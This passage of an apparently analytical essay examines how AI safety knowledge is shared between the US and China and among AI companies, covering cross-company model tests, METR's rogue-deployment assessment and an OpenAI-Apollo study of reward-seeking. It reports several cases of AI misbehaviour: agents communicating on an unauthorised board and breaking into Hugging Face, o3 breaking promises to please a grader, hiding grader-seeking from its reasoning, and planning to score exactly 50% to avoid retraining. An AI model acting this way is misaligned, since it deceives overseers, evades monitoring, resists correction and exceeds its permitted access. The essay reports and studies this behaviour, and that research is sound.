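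More recent figures fit better with an effect of policy. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, although the United States remains China's largest partner. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less American and Chinese collaboration. It cites Stanford University's finding that joint AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, or about 13% growth a year, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic could also account for some of that slowdown.

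### What this does to knowledge of risk

Safety research is a small part of the field and may not have followed the general trend. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. China kept that position through 2022, so joint safety research continued during the China Initiative. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it does not cover the years since ChatGPT's release, when companies began to build much more capable models. It also cannot show how many joint papers there would have been without the restrictions.

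The number of joint papers is only a rough measure of how much knowledge about AI risks the two countries share. Americans wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, and university researchers from the two countries can write a good paper together without learning anything about what either country's companies have found.

Access to models may matter more. Chinese companies release many of their best models with downloadable weights, so Americans can test them without permission, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, which makes it harder for Chinese researchers to test the leading American systems. Travel limits don't change this access, since papers and model files can still be sent across borders within minutes. The boycott after 1914, by contrast, coincided with long delays to journals.

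But researchers can learn little from a downloaded model about what happened while its developer was building it. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another messages on an unauthorised board, and the public learned of it only in August. If agents at a Chinese company had done the same, an American with a copy of the finished model would probably never have known. Researchers often share this kind of information in conversation, and the travel limits and the fear of investigation discourage those conversations.

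Governments have reasons to be careful about cooperating on safety. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, also make models more useful. Joint tests for biological or nuclear dangers could leak sensitive information, and a partner could plant a hidden weakness in software that both sides build. Bucknall and colleagues consider two areas more suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI.

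The best precedent cited for sharing AI safety information between the two countries comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Many descriptions of AI incidents would also help both countries while revealing little about how the systems were built. A warning about the message board that OpenAI's agents used, for example, would have revealed almost nothing about how to train a better model.

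### The channels that remain

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Most of the remaining cooperation between the United States and China is coordination.

The broadest scientific channel is a series of meetings in Singapore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presents the priorities agreed on by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, one of the companies that NeurIPS had mistakenly barred. The priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI,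 and tests that still work when a model can detect them.

The consensus covers which questions to study, so a company could endorse it without disclosing any of its own results. A companion report reveals more, because developers contributed information about how they manage the risks of AI agents. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio also leads, examines the evidence in more depth, with advice from experts from about 30 countries. But it reviews mainly published research, so it has gaps where companies haven't published what they know.

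Scientists from the two countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025). Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

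Official talks resumed in 2026, after a summit in Beijing in May. Former officials say such talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and risks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

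Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation would have been valuable. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who argues that the two sides can use such a system without trusting each other first. Lim and Kok also recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

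The channel has a more basic weakness as a source of knowledge, because it connects governments while companies make the discoveries. Lim and Kok note that the plans leave out the private sector. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and until then American officials would have had nothing to report. Either government might also hesitate to admit an incident that reveals how capable its country's models are. Relations are also tense. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, and China called the accusation groundless.

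### Whether less communication can help

Some philosophers of science have argued that scientists can know too much about one another's work. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer simulation to show that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results.

As in Weatherall and colleagues' models of tobacco propaganda, scientists compare a familiar method with a new one, which here works 50.1% of the time instead of 50%. They do not know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist tests whichever method currently seems better, perhaps 1,000 times, and learns the results of any colleagues they are connected to. If the new method succeeds k times in n tests, the odds that it is the better one change by a factor of

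((0.5 + ε) ÷ (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n),

where ε is the difference between the methods, here 0.001. With 480 successes in 1,000 tests, the odds fall by about 15%. Bad luck of some degree is common, since the new method succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches.

The danger is that all the scientists give up on the new method too early, even though it is better. Only tests of the new method provide information, so once everyone stops testing it, nobody will find out that they were wrong. If every scientist sees all the results, one unlucky run can discourage the whole community at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours, the unlucky run discourages a few of them while others carry on testing, and the later results can persuade the doubters to try the new method again.

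By this reasoning, a divide between American and Chinese researchers could keep a promising safety technique from being abandoned too early. Every American laboratory might drop the technique after an early paper reported that it had failed, while Chinese researchers who had not seen the paper kept developing it and eventually made it work.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. With ten scientists running 1,000 tests each per round, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable when the new method worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% there was no difference, because only about 5% of batches were misleading. Larger communities and larger batches of tests also reduced the advantage. With 100 scientists and the original 50.1% success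 rate, the ring reached the right answer every time and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

Isolation therefore helps only when a question is hard, the researchers are few and each study is small. An early version of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation", but the phrase is missing from the published abstract. The milder published wording is fairer, because parts of AI safety look like the hard case. Few groups can study frontier models from the inside, and the most serious failures may be too rare to show up often in tests. But in AI safety, an answer that takes a hundred times as long to find may come too late.

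The political divide also differs from Zollman's ring, in which every result can eventually influence everyone. Suppose that researchers in each country, working independently, have a 90% chance of judging a safety method correctly. The chance that at least one country is right is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, but the chance that both are right is 0.9², or 81%. If they shared everything and reached a single verdict with the same 90% reliability, both would be right 90% of the time. Separation therefore lowers the chance that both countries are right, even though it raises the chance that at least one is. Both need to be right because an AI system that escapes control in one country could harm people in the other, and a country with the correct answer can help only if it can convince the other.

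Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to keep rival ideas under study, such as having some researchers continue with an unpopular method or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. American and Chinese laboratories could follow that advice by working on different safety techniques and sharing their test results, including the failures.

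## Companies testing each other's models and opening them to outsiders

American and Chinese laboratories rarely run their safety tests on each other's models. Rival American companies rarely did either until the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models and published the results. In 2026 several companies also let outside researchers study models that customers never see. Each company lifted only some of its restrictions, so these cases help show which findings depend on which kind of access.

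### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. All six models were already on sale, and OpenAI (2025) accessed Claude through the same interface as any paying customer. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, because when a filter blocks a dangerous request, testers can't see how the model would have responded. According to Dataconomy, the tests left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. OpenAI released it in early August, about three weeks before the two reports appeared on 27 August.

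OpenAI found that Claude avoided false statements largely by declining to answer. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual knowledge without web access. On one of these tests, OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer, and o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If half of each model's answers were right, a model that refused 70% of 1,000 questions would give 150 right answers and 150 wrong ones, while a model that answered everything would give 500 of each. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers.

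OpenAI also tested for scheming, defined here as taking a forbidden action or lying about it. It ran each model through 13 artificial situations, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The comparison was not entirely fair, because OpenAI had developed nearly all the situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. If a developer keeps only the situations in which its own model misbehaves, that model will look worse than an equally good rival. Claude could therefore have been slightly more prone to scheming than OpenAI's models, despite the similar scores. The bias may have been small, though, because OpenAI did not use the models in the comparison to develop the tests.

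In another test, OpenAI tried about 20 ways of disguising each of 60 forbidden requests. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had often marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. Outsiders who saw only the scores would have had a misleading comparison of the models.

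The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks, design biological weapons and make drugs. Anthropic also found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, and acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks involving external tools.

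Neither company had published such a comparison before. OpenAI could already buy access to Claude, but it could not run Anthropic's private tests on its own models, so the exercise added more by applying each company's tests to the other's models than by providing access to them. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities, so the public may have learned more than OpenAI did. OpenAI did find it useful that Anthropic tested unusual subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

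### Why there was no second round

OpenAI described the tests as straightforward to run, but the two companies have not published another round. Earlier in 2026 they came close to an agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The contract would have been legally binding, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. It would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data.

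Talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about testing each other's models reached the contract stage and then failed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). The two companies had tested each other's models a year earlier, so Ehsan goes too far in describing a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. Still, the proposed contract excluded unreleased models, so even if the companies had signed it, it would have revealed little about the research model that was later responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

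A company can also test its rivals' public models without a reciprocal deal. Anthropic published tests of several developers' models in July 2026. It cautioned that its researchers had searched for failures and had often tailored the situations to particular models, so a lower failure rate might only mean that they had not found the situations in which a model fails. Anthropic has also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Anyone can use it to repeat some of this work, but only on models they already have access to.

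### METR's work inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on much deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had in February and March. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

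METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected this last point to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report without giving any company the right to approve it. It was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. Starting with private reports lets a company correct factual errors and act on evidence that is too sensitive to publish. But it means that the company already knows METR's conclusions when it chooses what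 evidence the public may see. Agreeing in advance on the kinds of evidence METR could publish would reduce the temptation to remove evidence that turned out to be embarrassing.

A company could also leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. The four companies that METR names all stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn after reading an unfavourable private report. METR could have announced at the start how many companies were taking part, so that readers could at least tell if one had withdrawn.

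METR said that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its offer to let them withdraw quietly and made it reluctant to contest some redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but a reader would want to know whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that flattered a company. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which probably made it easier to recruit four rivals but left customers and regulators unable to tell which was least careful.

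The warning has proved fairly accurate, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within about two months. The agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started them itself for a test. METR's conclusion was also too general to help the staff on call in June recognize that a particular alarm was serious.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and now lists Amazon among the companies in its pilot assessments. It ties these assessments to a company instead of a product launch, so they are suitable for models that may never be launched.

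Other arrangements give outsiders less. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant and had chances to sabotage the research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and lets them choose their methods, but its own experts judge how serious the results are and write the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

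### A finding that needed several versions of one model

Some questions can only be answered with access to a model at different points in its training. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

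In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

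grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it.

A model that ignores the grader would have a gap of zero or less. The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested.

They applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

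| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A researcher who had only that version could have measured the 78-point gap, but could not have known that it had grown during training. A researcher who tested both versions only in the setting that rewards honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, which would have wrongly suggested that training made the model more honest.

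The result comes from one training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions tested had no safety training, so the result also does not show that the o3 sold to customers behaved this way. But across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply become more suggestible.

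The study also makes the 2025 cross-tests harder to interpret. OpenAI's scheming tests included a similar promise to a supervisor, and OpenAI noticed that some models suspected they were being tested. A model with a low score might have been honest, or it might have guessed what the testers wanted to see.

Reading a model's reasoning would help, but it would miss some cases. In tests aimed at this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

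Six of the eight researchers were outsiders from Apollo, but they needed OpenAI to supply the saved versions. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, fifteen months before the study appeared. The model's age probably made it easier to share, since competitors could learn little from it, but it also meant the warning came late. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, recommends checking saved versions for this tendency during training. For now, a company would have to do that itself or give outsiders access.

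Outsiders can at least check the method on models with downloadable weights. Redwood Research trained one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues found that with this training, the model's average grader gap on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

### What university researchers can use

University researchers usually lack both saved versions of frontier models and the means to make their own. Research published in *Science* in 2023, summarised by Eastwood in *Study*, found that companies built the largest AI model of the year 96% of the time and that their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. About 70% of people with doctorates in AI went to work in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, American agencies outside the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as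 Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. These figures are old, and companies have since increased their spending enormously.

Limited computing power restricts some kinds of research more than others. A university can afford to ask a commercial model thousands of questions. But to find out whether a training method causes a dangerous tendency, researchers need to train one model with the method and a similar one without it. They can do this with small models, but these may not be capable enough to show the tendency. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo models from different points in training, which lets academics study how a behaviour develops, though not in a frontier model.

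Another obstacle is that OpenAI shows customers only a summary of what its reasoning models write before they answer. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 report, o3 was told that a high score would lead to retraining that removed some of its knowledge, and it planned to answer several questions wrongly and score exactly 50%. OpenAI could read the plan, but a customer without the reasoning text might have seen only a mediocre score and concluded that the model was not very capable.

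Companies can also close the account of anyone who breaks their terms of use, which commonly forbid using a model to develop competing ones. After the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team, alleging that it was using Claude to improve competing products. Dataconomy reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Safety tests can easily look like misuse, although this dispute was not about safety research. A researcher who checks whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and an automatic filter may not be able to distinguish the test from misuse. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies to protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account closures.

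Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research. This division of labour is sensible because academics with secure jobs risk less by reporting an unwelcome finding than an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill. But academics cannot reproduce a result like the one on o3 without the saved versions of the model. A company would lose little by sharing the saved versions of a model more than a year old under an agreement that lets academics publish freely.

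### Competition law, trade secrets and fear of comparison

American competition law gives companies a reason to be careful about what they share with each other. It forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging prices or release plans can help companies avoid competing. Sharing test results is much less likely to have that effect. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission similarly said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

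In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes the talks as work on steps to address safety problems. OpenAI believed that such coordination did not need a special exemption from competition law, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. This is an interested company's view and not a court's, but it makes competition law a weaker excuse for not sharing test results.

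Days before Lehane spoke, Dario Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had expressed support. An agreement to slow down would be legally riskier than one to exchange test results. If rivals agreed to delay their products, customers would have less choice, which is the kind of harm competition law exists to prevent. Companies that want both agreements would be wise to keep them separate, so that legal doubts about a slowdown don't delay the exchange of test results.

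Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for caution, though its strength depends on what a company shares. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a finding that it sometimes lies, but could use the full text of the model's reasoning to train its own. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment concerned evidence that might similarly have helped rivals. The tests are also valuable, and a developer that receives them could train its model to pass. An independent body could reduce this risk by running both companies' tests without showing either company the other's. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the American and British government institutes could help standardise such work.

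A company that expects to do badly has good reason to refuse cross-testing, and this fear of comparison may be the hardest obstacle to remove. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from its tests, but readers could easily use the two reports to rank the models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, for example, presented the exercise as a way for businesses to choose models.

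In theory, if the safest company agrees to be compared with its rivals, customers will suspect those that refuse, so the second safest should agree too, and then the third. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if outsiders know who refused, and they may not if a company withdraws quietly or negotiates in private. The public learned of the failed 2026 deal from a news report and still does not know which company, if either, was more reluctant.

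### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have one permanent arrangement for sharing information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping with biological weapons and acting autonomously. At first, only member companies could take part. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies about some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings.

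In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information of all these kinds, including collections of methods for getting around safeguards. It said that the exchanges had helped companies make their models safer while protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. The agreement may be working well, but outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account, because the update doesn't include the number of reports, an example of a danger that a company averted, or any indication of how quickly members share what they find.

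The agents' message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would have been a good test of the agreement, which covers models that act autonomously and so seems to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists no update after an issue brief of 12 May, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI warned the other members. That brief says developers may also tell governments about early test results, but this is voluntary and may be informal.

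Lehane compared cooperation on AI safety to aviation, where companies have long helped one another prevent accidents. Aviation also has a public record of dangerous incidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed identifying details, and published many of the reports in a searchable database. NASA neither runs an airline nor enforces the safety rules, so people can report mistakes to it with less fear. The Frontier Model Forum lacks that independence because its members are the developers themselves. It could still publish how many reports it receives in each category every year and how long a company typically takes to warn the others after discovering a problem. Those figures would not help an attacker or identify the company with the most problems.
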